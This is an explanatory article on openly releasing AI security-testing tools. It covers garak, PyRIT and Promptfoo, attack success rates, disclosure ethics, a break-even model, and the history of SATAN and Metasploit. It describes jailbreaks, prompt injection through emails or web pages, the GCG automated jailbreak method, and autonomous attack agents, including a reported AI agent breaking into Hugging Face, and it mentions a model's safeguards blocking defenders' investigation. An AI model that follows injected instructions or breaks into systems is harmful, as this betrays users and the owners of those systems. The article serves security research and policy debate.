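# Open release of security testing tools for AI systems: access, misuse and testing before release

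## AI security testing tools and what it means to release them openly

AI security testing tools are software, prompt collections and published methods for finding weaknesses in an AI system by attacking it. Most target large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs in which a model calls other software and acts on someone's behalf). Specialists use the term "red teaming" for testing a system by acting as its attacker. The term comes from the military by way of conventional computer security, where free attack tools have circulated for decades.

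Many of the AI tools are free too. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and the UK government each publish one, and in 2026 OpenAI bought the company behind another. These are open releases, meaning anyone can obtain and run the tool without vetting. The tools are also dual use, which means they can be used for both defence and attack. An outsider can find a chatbot's failures with the same program the company uses to test it, which is why people have long argued over whether to publish such tools.

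### What the tools look for

A model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors its use. These measures are the model's safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. The attacker is normally the user.

A stranger can carry out a prompt injection attack by hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. The instructions make the system act against its user or operator. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, said in Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source* in late 2024 that anybody who can influence the data an AI system takes in may be able to take over the system. In some tools, the term has a looser meaning that also covers a user's own typed attempts to override the developer's instructions.

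Data leakage can mean that a model reproduces passages from its training data, or that an application passes private conversations to someone who should not have them. Misclassification is an older problem and mostly affects classifiers, which sort things into categories. An attacker alters an image slightly, and the classifier gives it the wrong label although a person would notice nothing odd.

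Tools for those older systems came first, but they did not transfer well. Microsoft released one called Counterfit in 2021 and found that it did not meet the company's needs for generative models (Microsoft, 2024). Its red team gave three reasons why such models need to be tested differently: testers have to look for offensive or false content as well as security flaws, the same input can produce different outputs, and the systems vary widely in design, from standalone chat interfaces to models built into existing products.

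What counts as a failure is also less obvious in AI systems than in ordinary software. In the paper that introduced NVIDIA's tool *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out that an attack only makes sense relative to what the application's builder intended. A stream of insults is a fault in a bank's help desk but may be fine in a tool for crime novelists. So a testing tool can report what a system did, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters.

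### How a testing tool works

Suppose a retailer has built a customer-service assistant on a commercial language model and wants to know before launch whether a customer could prompt it to reveal other people's orders. The usual tool for testing this has four parts.

1. **A store of attacks.** In garak these are "probes", each aimed at one kind of failure, and a run can send thousands of prompts. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, keeps datasets of prompts and templates, plus "converters" that rewrite a prompt: they can translate it, rephrase it many times over, or move it into an image or a document. Garak has a similar component. Rewriting matters because a filter that catches one wording may miss the next.
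2. **A connection to the target.** As Derczynski and colleagues define it, the target can be anything that takes text in and gives text back. The retailer can therefore point the tool at the finished assistant, with its own instructions and database access, and does not have to settle for testing the bare model underneath.
3. **A detector or judge.** This component scores each reply. The simplest kind searches for telltale words. Others use a trained classifier, or ask a second language model whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal. All of them make mistakes.
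4. **A report.** Garak logs every prompt and reply, keeps a separate list of the attempts that worked, and produces a summary page with the worst results first. It can sort the findings under the headings of the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a list of common weaknesses that an industry security group maintains.

In the simplest setup, the tool sends each prompt once. In a multi-turn attack, the tool sends a message, the judge scores the reply, and the tool uses the score to shape the next message. This repeats until the attack reaches its goal or fails. Microsoft documents both styles for PyRIT and describes the parts as interchangeable, so a prompt from one attack can be used in another. Garak has a module in which one model attacks another, though the project's package page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, still labelled it a prototype in mid-2026. The module ran on a small,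 old model and tried only to elicit toxic language.

The tool mainly makes testing faster. Microsoft reports that in a single exercise on a Copilot product, its red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies within hours, work that had previously taken weeks. Microsoft also says that the tool does not replace manual testing. It identifies areas that may have problems, which a person then explores by hand.

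### Attack success rate

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts judged successful. If a tool makes 200 attempts and 30 are judged successful, the rate is 15%.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes jailbreaking as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is yes. Here G is the attacker's goal, LLM(P) is the model's reply, and JUDGE is a function that takes the reply and the goal and returns yes or no. The attack success rate is the share of attempts for which the judge returns yes, so changing the judge can change the rate even when the model's replies stay the same.

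Changing what counts as an attempt can also change the success rate. Garak by default requests ten replies to every prompt, because replies vary. Suppose the 200 attempts above were 20 prompts with ten replies each. The 30 successes might come from three prompts that worked every time, or from all 20 prompts, with ten working once and ten working twice. The rate per reply is 15% in both cases. But an attacker who can try repeatedly cares whether a prompt works at least once, and by that measure the success rate is 15% in the first case and 100% in the second.

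Chao and colleagues built their benchmark partly because published work computed attack success rates in ways that nobody could compare. The tool garak displays the number of replies that seemed acceptable, not the number of successful attacks, so a result of 170 out of 200 means an attack success rate of 15%. A low rate can also make a model look more secure than it is. Chao and colleagues note that when testers reuse prompts developed against an undefended model, the result is only a lower bound on what an attack tailored to the defence could achieve.

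### What there is to release

"Releasing a testing tool" can mean quite different things, and they differ in how much work they leave to the recipient.

A paper that describes a method leaves the most work to the user. Derczynski and colleagues write that before general tools existed, red teams had to hope that a paper's authors would publish code, or else build the method themselves from the description. That kept out most attackers and defenders who lacked the training. A prompt collection leaves little work because using one takes no programming. But developers update their models, sometimes daily, and prompts that used to work stop working.

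Attack code falls between the two, and it stays useful for longer because it can produce new attacks when the old ones fail. In July 2023, researchers published GCG, a method that searches automatically for text that defeats a model's refusals. The consultancy Bishop Fox released Broken Hill, a free program based on GCG, in September 2024. Dark Reading reported that the program worked on more than two dozen models and could defeat some of the extra filters that companies place in front of them. However, research code of this sort often needs a good deal of modification to run outside the set-up it was written for.

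General frameworks such as garak and PyRIT supply the connections to models, the judges and the reports, so a contributor who wants to add an attack writes only the attack. PyRIT's documentation says that research papers outline hundreds of attacks and invites contributors to turn them into modules. Once an attack is a module, people can run it without having read the paper. This is probably the biggest practical difference between publishing a method and publishing a tool, and it applies to attackers as well as defenders.

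A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring so that results from different models are comparable. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, which are included to expose models that refuse everything. It comes with an archive of working jailbreak prompts, a public leaderboard and the evaluation code. A research group could release these parts separately, for example by publishing the requests and the leaderboard but withholding the jailbreak prompts.

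Finally, a hosted scanner runs on the supplier's servers. The customer gets results without installing anything, and the supplier knows who is testing what and can close an account. Microsoft offers one in its Foundry service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which was in public preview in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It runs on PyRIT, which is free to download, so requiring an account does little to keep the underlying attacks from anyone.

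### Degrees of access

The least open choice is to publish nothing. The next is to report that an attack works and how often, but keep the prompts or code private. Chao and colleagues found many jailbreaking papers that did this, commonly because the researchers feared misuse. As a result, other researchers could not reproduce the work.

Under gated access, the owner gives the tool or method only to vetted users, such as model developers or accredited testers. Coordinated disclosure delays public release: the finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Both can apply to the same item, which may start out private, then go to a few developers, and become public months later. A hosted service open to any customer is less restrictive than either, because the supplier can see who the users are but has not chosen them.

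The most open forms of release are free downloads and, beyond them, full open source, where the public gets the code and a licence to change and share it. The leading tools use the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. These are permissive licences, which let anyone use, alter and resell the code for any purpose, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices. Neither licence restricts use by attackers. Open release cannot be undone in practice, because a developer who deletes a project cannot delete other people's copies.

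An attacker with access to the tool also needs a model to connect it to. For a commercial model, that generally means an account with the supplier, who can monitor it and shut it down. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without such a supplier. The effect of releasing a tool openly therefore depends on which model its user connects it to.

### The leading open tools in late 2026

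Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source projects, with licences and release dates taken from GitHub on 9 November. Five of the projects are most relevant here.

| Tool | Maker | Licence | Latest release | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | Scanning a model or chat system for many known weaknesses |
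| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | Scripted attacks, including multi-turn ones, by a red team |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | Repeated tests of applications and agents during development |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) | General evaluation of models and agents |
| A.I.G | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (5 November 2026) | Testing agents and scanning the software around them |

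**garak** is the closest to a ready-made scanner. Its developers modelled it on Nmap, a 1997 program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. By default, garak runs all its probes, which cover jailbreaks, prompt injection (including instructions disguised by text encoding), replay of training data and requests for malicious code. Another probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, because a criminal could register an invented name and wait for people to install the package. NVIDIA says on the garak home page that the aim is to "lift the LLM security poverty line".

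**PyRIT** began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts inside Microsoft's red team, and the company released it in February 2024. It requires more work from its users. In *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on a Microsoft blog, vsriramdas (2026) counts more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies, but warns that a team still has to assemble these building blocks into a routine test. PyRIT now has a graphical interface for manual attacks. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, also added techniques from garak, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake. This shows how an attack added to one open project can spread to others.

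**Promptfoo** suits developers more than specialist attackers. Teams can run it automatically each time they change an application. It started as an open-source framework and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company, subject to the usual closing conditions, and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Its listed targets are prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside an agent's rules. OpenAI said that work on the open-source project would continue. By November, Agent Security Index described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and the free community edition as limited to 10,000 probes a month. A leading developer of AI models now owns one of the main tools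 for finding faults in them. That need not weaken the tool, but it gives outside users a reason to watch how the open version changes.

**Inspect** is the most general of the five tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, publishes it for many kinds of evaluation, including capability tests unrelated to attacks. It becomes a security testing tool when someone loads attacks into it.

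Of the tools covered here, **A.I.G** (AI-Infra-Guard) tests the most outside the model itself. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) presented the tool and argued that jailbreaks are only part of the danger, and that the servers and connectors around a model need checking too. According to the project summary on Trendshift's *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard*, it combines jailbreak evaluation with scans of agents, "skills" (add-ons that give an agent new abilities), infrastructure, and servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In April 2026 the lab reported using it to scan more than 50,000 skills on one public marketplace. A.I.G's own web platform has no login, so Agent Security Index advises users never to expose it to the internet.

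### AI systems that attack ordinary software

News coverage often conflates these tools with AI systems that find or exploit flaws in ordinary computers. In March 2026, three days before the Promptfoo purchase, OpenAI introduced Codex Security, an AI system that examines the code of conventional software projects and proposes repairs. According to company figures reported in TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes for test users in the 30 days before its introduction and made 792 critical findings. Promptfoo, by contrast, examines AI systems and need not contain much AI itself. The two categories overlap somewhat, since A.I.G's infrastructure scan looks for known flaws in conventional server software that runs AI. Who should hold an AI system that can break into computers is a separate question, discussed here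 only for comparison.

### The two claims

The first claim is that open tools make it standard practice for developers to attack their own models and applications before release. When Microsoft presented PyRIT, it said that sharing red-teaming resources "raises all boats", and Derczynski and colleagues want people without expertise to be able to assess a model quickly. The claim holds only if developers who would otherwise have shipped an untested product run the freely available tools and fix what they find.

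The second claim is that open tools help attackers, who may also lack expertise and can save the same weeks of work. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. The jailbreak prompts in PyRIT's first release were already public and well known, so repackaging them may have added little risk. Marginal risk is harder to judge for a program that writes new attacks against any model the user chooses. Both claims could be true of the same tool.

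## The theoretical case for and against publishing attack methods

Supporters of open release usually defend it in a sentence or two. In full, their argument has five steps:

1. Attackers already know the methods, or could soon work them out.
2. Secrecy therefore keeps the methods only from defenders.
3. Free tools make it cheaper for defenders to test their systems.
4. Once testing is cheap, developers do it routinely.
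5. Once testing is routine, buyers and regulators can insist on it.

Ethics statements in research papers often include only the first step of this argument. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which describes a weakness in one family of language models, argues that determined attackers could find the flaw by themselves, so withholding it would leave practitioners unaware of the threat. If that is right, publication does little harm. Whether publication makes testing before release normal depends on the later steps, which are claims about how companies behave.

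In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) defend the open testing tool they built at the University of Oulu. They accept that attackers can use it to look for weak systems, but argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. Their argument compares open release with no release at all. Under gated access, vetted defenders would have the tools too, so the argument is strongest for defenders whom a gatekeeper would overlook or turn away, such as a small company with no security staff.

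### What attackers already have

Some methods are easy to rediscover. In *Why I attack*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) describes stealing part of a commercial OpenAI model for a few hundred dollars. He told OpenAI, which rolled out a fix before he published. Someone else had found the same attack independently and published it a week later.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator, GPT-2, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss this case in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which sets out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They call knowledge that attackers would obtain even without the publication "counterfactual possession".

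They agree that publishing a method does less harm if attackers would have obtained it anyway ("counterfactual possession"), but they warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. A state intelligence service may be able to rediscover a method that an ordinary fraudster cannot. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone".

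Who benefits from a release depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight helps skilled people who could not have reached it on their own. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A packaged tool can therefore still help attackers even if a public paper already describes the method.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but it does not measure the marginal risk of a single release, which is small if an equivalent will appear next week.

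### Whether secrecy protects anyone

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defense. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay safe even if the enemy captures it. Experts now use "security by obscurity" as a term of criticism for systems that rely mainly on outsiders not knowing how they work.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They discuss transparency in general rather than attack tools, but much of their reasoning applies to both. They concede that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, and designers elsewhere will repeat a mistake they have never heard of.

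The best example in favour of publishing attack methods is anonymisation. Companies and governments used to publish personal data after removing the names, although experts had expressed doubts about this for years. Practice changed after researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data, including data from AOL and Netflix. Warnings alone had not been enough, which is a good reason to publish working demonstrations but a weaker reason to publish a program that lets anyone repeat them.

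The security tradition's support for openness is also more qualified than its slogans imply. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally favour coordinated disclosure over immediate publication. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

It can be harder to know whom to tell about a flaw when the flaw is in an AI system. If a model has memorised private records, for example, the affected parties could include its developer, the owner of the records and the people described in them, and their interests may conflict.

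Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that withholding research can also do harm by concentrating power in a few wealthy research groups and countries. They trace much of the dispute to different beliefs about the risks on each side, whether restriction would stop misuse, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects those systems soon may want to practise restraint now, even if today's releases are fairly harmless.

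### From a free tool to routine testing

Testing takes time and skill as well as software. Lempinen and colleagues describe the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an older open tool, as comprehensive but slow to learn for anyone who wants to create custom attacks. Fixing the problems found in a test may take even more skill. The retailer from the earlier example can restrict its assistant's access to customer orders or add a filter, but it cannot retrain its supplier's model.

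Testing a model only with fixed attack scripts can also give a developer false confidence. Lempinen and colleagues tried 25 scripted, multi-turn jailbreaks on each of nine open-weight models and read the replies themselves to count successes. They found 19 successes in 225 attempts when they sent the scripts as written, and 108 when a small second model adapted the later messages to the target's replies.

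The tool's automatic judge flagged 60 successes in the run with fixed scripts, but 44 were false alarms. A company without specialists could waste days investigating them. Lempinen and colleagues also say that the tool cannot fully assess a system's security.

Another problem with publishing a test is that if buyers start to ask for a good score on a public set of attacks, a developer can train its model to refuse those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Hall and colleagues discuss. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

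The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that cheap testing will become routine, because a company can ignore a free tool. Hall and colleagues argue that companies seem to have little incentive to be transparent, that the harm from computer failures often feels intangible, and that users create little market demand. They suggest that regulation may be needed. The same reasoning applies to testing, since many of the people an insecure chatbot harms did not choose it.

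So the last steps of the argument may be in the wrong order, because buyers and regulators might have to demand testing before most companies will do it. Free tools would still help, because a regulator can more easily require a test that every company can afford to run.

### The case against release

Critics worry mainly that a tool lowers the skill an attacker needs, that it spreads faster than fixes do, that developers cannot repair some AI weaknesses the way they patch software, and that a method that works on one model may work on others.

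*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends against complete openness by default. It distinguishes releases that only document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. On this view, the risk is greatest when attacks transfer between systems, work at scale or affect open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. Public reports could still include overall results, broad attack categories, scoring methods and sanitised examples.

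Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps sort out these concerns. Their examples were mostly about AI as a weapon, such as fake news and cloned voices, so the last column below applies their questions to a different case.

| Factor | Question | Tools that attack AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers' other sources | Would attackers discover the method or get it from each other? | Likely for prompts that already circulate, less likely for a new automated method |
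| Attackers' capacity | Would they notice the work, understand it and have the other resources they need? | A paper often demands programming skill; a packaged tool demands less |
| Transfer from defence to attack | Can attackers use defensive knowledge? | Yes, if they can rehearse against a published filter or judge |
| Defenders' other sources | Would defenders have known anyway? | More likely at a large developer than at a small company using its model |
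| Defenders' capacity and effort | Can they use the work, and how many more people will look for a fix? | Open code lets outsiders help, but many deployers lack specialists |
| Availability of a fix | Does the weakness lie in the basic design? | Developers can block a known prompt more easily than a whole class of attacks |
| Cost of spreading the fix | Can one party impose it centrally? | A supplier can update a hosted model for everyone, but cannot update downloaded copies |

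Defensive tools can also help attackers, which is easy to overlook. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents both Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and a detector for them. Filtering Grover's output with the detector left articles that were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples.

Under this framework, the case for publishing is strong for ordinary software flaws. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. The case is weak for physical locks. Locksmiths called the researcher Matt Blaze irresponsible after he published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system.

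Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix.

This reason mostly does not apply to tools that attack AI systems, because the weakness is in a technical product and somebody is responsible for it. But jailbreaks are hard to fix for a different reason, which puts them somewhere between software flaws and master keys. According to a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site for essays linked to a machine-learning conference, developers' patches do not remove the underlying vulnerability, and a small change to the attack can defeat the updated safeguards. Text produced by GCG, the automated method described earlier,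 also transferred across models, so one publication can create work for several developers, none of whom can fully fix the problem.

### What to do about flaws that nobody can fix

Carlini gives developers time to patch a flaw before publishing if a patch is possible. Otherwise he favours publishing at once, because a private warning achieves nothing and more people come to rely on the broken system every day. Shevlane and Dafoe would instead count the lack of a fix as a reason for caution, since it removes much of the defensive benefit of publishing.

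Two of Carlini's own cases illustrate the difference. Glaze is a program that alters artists' images to stop AI developers from training on them. Carlini co-wrote a paper that broke it, and he wanted to publish early because artists could not recall images they had already posted but could avoid posting more. As a student at Berkeley, he found a serious flaw in the university's enrolment system and kept quiet for four years. Publication would have protected nobody, because the people who had built the system had left and students could not stop using it.

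For both prompt injection and jailbreaks, the case for publishing an attack depends on whether people can protect themselves once they know about it. They often can with prompt injection. A company that learns of the danger may decide not to let its assistant read outside email and private files in the same session. But a jailbreak may harm someone who has no control over the chatbot, such as the target of a scam that a criminal wrote with a jailbroken model. Carlini's argument for publishing quickly is therefore stronger for prompt injection, though even there a clear warning may provide most of the benefit without a ready-made tool.

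He says he publishes attacks mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, but also because nobody can fix a system without knowing it is broken. When an attack reveals a new class of flaw, publication lets other designers avoid it. He adds that a defence has to be tested against attacks designed specifically to break it, and that no standard benchmark can replace them. That is a good argument for publishing attack research, but it also limits what a company can learn from running someone else's tool with the default settings.

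### Whether new jailbreak papers add anything

The ICLR Blogposts essay accepts that early jailbreak research was valuable but argues that most new papers add little. Researchers invent another fictional scenario or text encoding and report, say, a 5% higher success rate on models already known to be vulnerable. Researchers still evaluate defences with the original GCG attack and have largely ignored later versions that improve on it slightly. The writer prefers papers that break a defence claimed to be robust, reveal a new kind of vulnerability or examine new settings such as agents.

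Colleagues replied that researchers are poor judges of their own impact, that incremental papers bring people into the field who may later do something more important, and that systems have become harder to break in practice. The writer largely agreed that such papers help build a community, but attributed most of the practical progress to closed commercial systems with many components, which are harder for outsiders to evaluate. In the worst case, all of these systems had still been broken in some way.

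If the essay is right, the usual defence of publication is weak for many of these papers, because defenders learn almost nothing from them. Attackers can still benefit, since they need only a prompt that works today, and a trivial variation may work after the developer has blocked the original. A research group could publish the finding without the working prompts and lose little of its scientific value.

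### Autonomous attack agents

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) examines AI agents that break into ordinary computer systems. Some of the problems with these agents also arise when a testing tool uses one model to write attacks on another.

Happe and colleagues identify three ways in which autonomous agents are less predictable than older tools. An agent's decisions vary and are difficult to explain. Its impact is open-ended because it pursues a goal rather than following a fixed script. Using it also takes so little skill that nobody can say who will use it. Older tools usually had only one of these problems. Metasploit, a free program for exploiting known software flaws, gave more people access to attacks, but its developers curated the attacks and its user chose the target. Happe and colleagues argue that with an autonomous agent,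 limits in one area no longer make up for the lack of limits in another.

Coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise, works less well for the release of an agent that looks for whatever flaws it can find, because there is no single vendor to warn and no patch to wait for.

It also means that a judgement about risk can go out of date. Many researchers have argued that their prototypes were too weak for real misuse, but a user can later connect the same program to a better model. The success rate of Cochise, one such agent, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models, according to its developers. A collection of fixed prompts doesn't have this problem, and a testing tool like AVISE has a milder version of it, since its user could replace the small model that adapts the attacks.

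Researchers often mention the danger of misuse without doing much about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI attack agents, 31 of which acknowledged that their work was dual use. Only eight reported specific countermeasures, such as disclosing the flaws they found, restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Half of the 54 released their source code or prompts, and 70% of those papers acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest, so acknowledging dual use is weak evidence that researchers withheld anything.

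Happe and colleagues conclude that attack agents favour attackers in the short term but may eventually give more organisations access to security testing. Some of their evidence already points to gains for defenders. Mozilla, describing its work with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reported 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. This case shows that AI attack skills can help defenders, but not that everyone needs to have them, because Anthropic had limited public access to the model.

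Happe and colleagues also give an example of restrictions hurting a defender. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so they switched to an open-weight model. Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models in general, but they would control access to models with offensive skills and check who the customers are. This scheme would need to give legitimate defenders access quickly in an emergency.

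### A simple break-even model

A little arithmetic shows how the two sides' claims interact. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose attackers make A attempts, spread evenly over all the companies that deploy AI systems, and a share w of the attempts succeed. A tool's release multiplies the number of attempts by m. It also persuades an extra share f of deployers to test their systems, and each of them fixes a share r of its weaknesses. Attempts against those deployers now succeed at the lower rate of w × (1 − r). The total number of successful attacks is then

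m × A × [(1 − f) × w + f × w × (1 − r)] = m × A × w × (1 − f × r).

Before release it was A × w. Release breaks even when the two are equal, which means m × (1 − f × r) = 1, or

f × r = 1 − 1/m.

| Attempts multiply by (m) | f × r needed to break even | One way to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | about 9% | 30% of deployers each fix about 30% of their weaknesses |
| 1.5 | about 33% | Half of deployers each fix two thirds |
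| 2 | 50% | Two thirds of deployers each fix three quarters |
| 4 | 75% | Three quarters of deployers each fix everything |

When m is close to 1, even a modest increase in testing makes release worthwhile, so it matters a great deal whether attackers already have the method. New testers count towards f, but a company that would have tested anyway with a commercial product counts only if the free tool finds more.

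Higher adoption cannot always compensate for a high m. If deployers can fix only half their weaknesses, release cannot break even once attempts more than double, even if every deployer takes part. The outlook is better for hosted models, because a supplier that fixes its model protects all its customers at once, so f can rise very quickly.

The model fails if attackers move to untested systems. Suppose a share s of the attempts that would have hit the newly tested deployers go to untested ones instead. The break-even condition becomes f × r × (1 − s) = 1 − 1/m. If attempts rise by half and half of deployers fix two thirds of their weaknesses, successful attacks stay level as long as no attackers move. If half of the affected attempts move, successful attacks rise by 25%. If all of them move, successful attacks rise by 50%, and the testing prevents none overall. Attackers could well move,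 because they can use the same scanners to find weaker companies.

Persistent attackers cause a different error. If a company fixes six of its nine weaknesses, someone who tries all nine will still get in. Against such attackers, the effective value of r is close to zero until the company has fixed nearly everything.

Timing also matters, because attackers can use a tool on the day it appears, while deployers have to learn it, run it and fix what it finds. If attempts rise by half immediately but testing takes a year to reach the break-even point, there will be extra attacks during that year. Release makes up for them only if deployers later fix more than the formula requires.

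## Evidence from conventional security tools

Nobody has measured the quantities in that break-even model for AI systems. The nearest comparison is conventional computer security, where people have given away attack tools for more than thirty years and argued about it in much the same terms. Even there, evidence is scarce. In a 2020 conference talk, *The OST map*, Litvak noted that little research supported either side. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) still knew of no academic work on the ethics of open-source penetration testing tools, which people use to break into a system with its owner's permission.

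### SATAN

On 5 April 1995 Dan Farmer, a Californian security specialist, and Wietse Venema, a Dutch computer scientist, released a free program called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). The user chose a part of the Internet and SATAN probed each system there that responded, as Fisher's *A Look at SATAN* explained to administrators at the time. The program then listed the flaws it found and how to fix them.

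Brown reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (1995) that all the flaws SATAN checked for were already public, but in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look them up. SATAN gave that knowledge to anybody with a Unix machine, which mostly meant people at universities and large companies. One industry newspaper compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, parted with him over the plan to release it.

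CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to Internet security incidents, examined a test version of SATAN. It published its first advisory on the tool, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. In a later version of the advisory, CERT/CC described SATAN as a tool for administrators, but expected its wide distribution and ease of use to attract malicious users too. It also had to warn people about a security hole in SATAN itself.

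The incident figures for 1995, the year SATAN was released, do not show the feared wave of break-ins. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's files for 1989 to 1995. The yearly number rose by at least 41% every year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995. CERT/CC counted differently and got higher numbers, but they were nearly flat too. Its published total for 1994 was 2,340, and its manager, Richard Pethia, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that there had been over 2,400 incidents in 1995.

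This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because administrators could not report break-ins they had not noticed. Howard also warns that yearly incident counts are a poor guide, since one incident might involve a single site and another hundreds. Only 18% of his records mention any tool, and 2.6% mention a scanner, the category SATAN belongs to. The data make a flood of reported break-ins in 1995 very unlikely, but they cannot show how many of that year's intruders used SATAN.

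The release may also have added less risk than people feared. Two days after it, the author of a rival scanner called ISS mocked the predictions on the mailing list Bugtraq and mentioned that his own free program ran many more checks. He had a product to promote, but he was right that a similar tool was already available. CERT/CC had issued an advisory about ISS in 1993.

SATAN did not lead to a quick wave of repairs either. In late 1996 Farmer used it, with some extra tests, to check about 2,200 systems without asking their owners. About 1,700 hosted prominent websites, including those of banks, newspapers and federal agencies, and he picked the rest more or less at random. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported serious potential weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, about twice the rate in the random group. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel,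 1996) classed 31% of the prominent sites as highly vulnerable and 34% as somewhat vulnerable. Hardly anyone noticed the scan, and Farmer's *Testing methodology* notes mention three e-mails from the people responsible for the systems.

Farmer said that this was not a serious statistical survey, and he had no figures from before the release for comparison. Still, anyone had been able to download SATAN for about twenty months, and many well-known organisations had not closed holes that a free program could find. Pethia's testimony suggests that this was because administrators were overworked and struggled to keep up with security news, and managers gave security a low priority. He also did not expect vendors to change until customers demanded safer products.

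### Metasploit

Metasploit, which the security researcher H D Moore released in October 2003, could exploit weaknesses, whereas SATAN only reported them. The user selects a target, an exploit and a payload, which is the code that runs if the exploit works. The first version had 11 exploits. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and its *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) counts 18 exploits by April 2004 and 1,000 by December 2012.

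There was already plenty of exploit code on the Internet in 2003, but much of it worked badly. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes six months of work on the problem. Moore found that most public exploits were useless to professional testers because they relied on fixed memory addresses, outdated components and undocumented limits. Metasploit gave exploit writers a common design that avoided these faults. Reliable code helps attackers as much as testers, and turning a jailbreak paper into a PyRIT module is the same kind of change.

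Moore told Assured (2025) that he had been frustrated with software vendors who wanted to criminalize publishing exploits, at a time when only rich companies could afford testing tools. He wanted exploits to be "high-quality, trustworthy, free, and boring". In InformationWeek's *Why Metasploit Publishes Hacker Tools*, he gave the more practical reason that without exploit code, an administrator has to trust that a patch has worked. Moore usually waited for the patch before he published, but made exceptions when a vendor was slow. Metasploit left the decision to whoever wrote each exploit.

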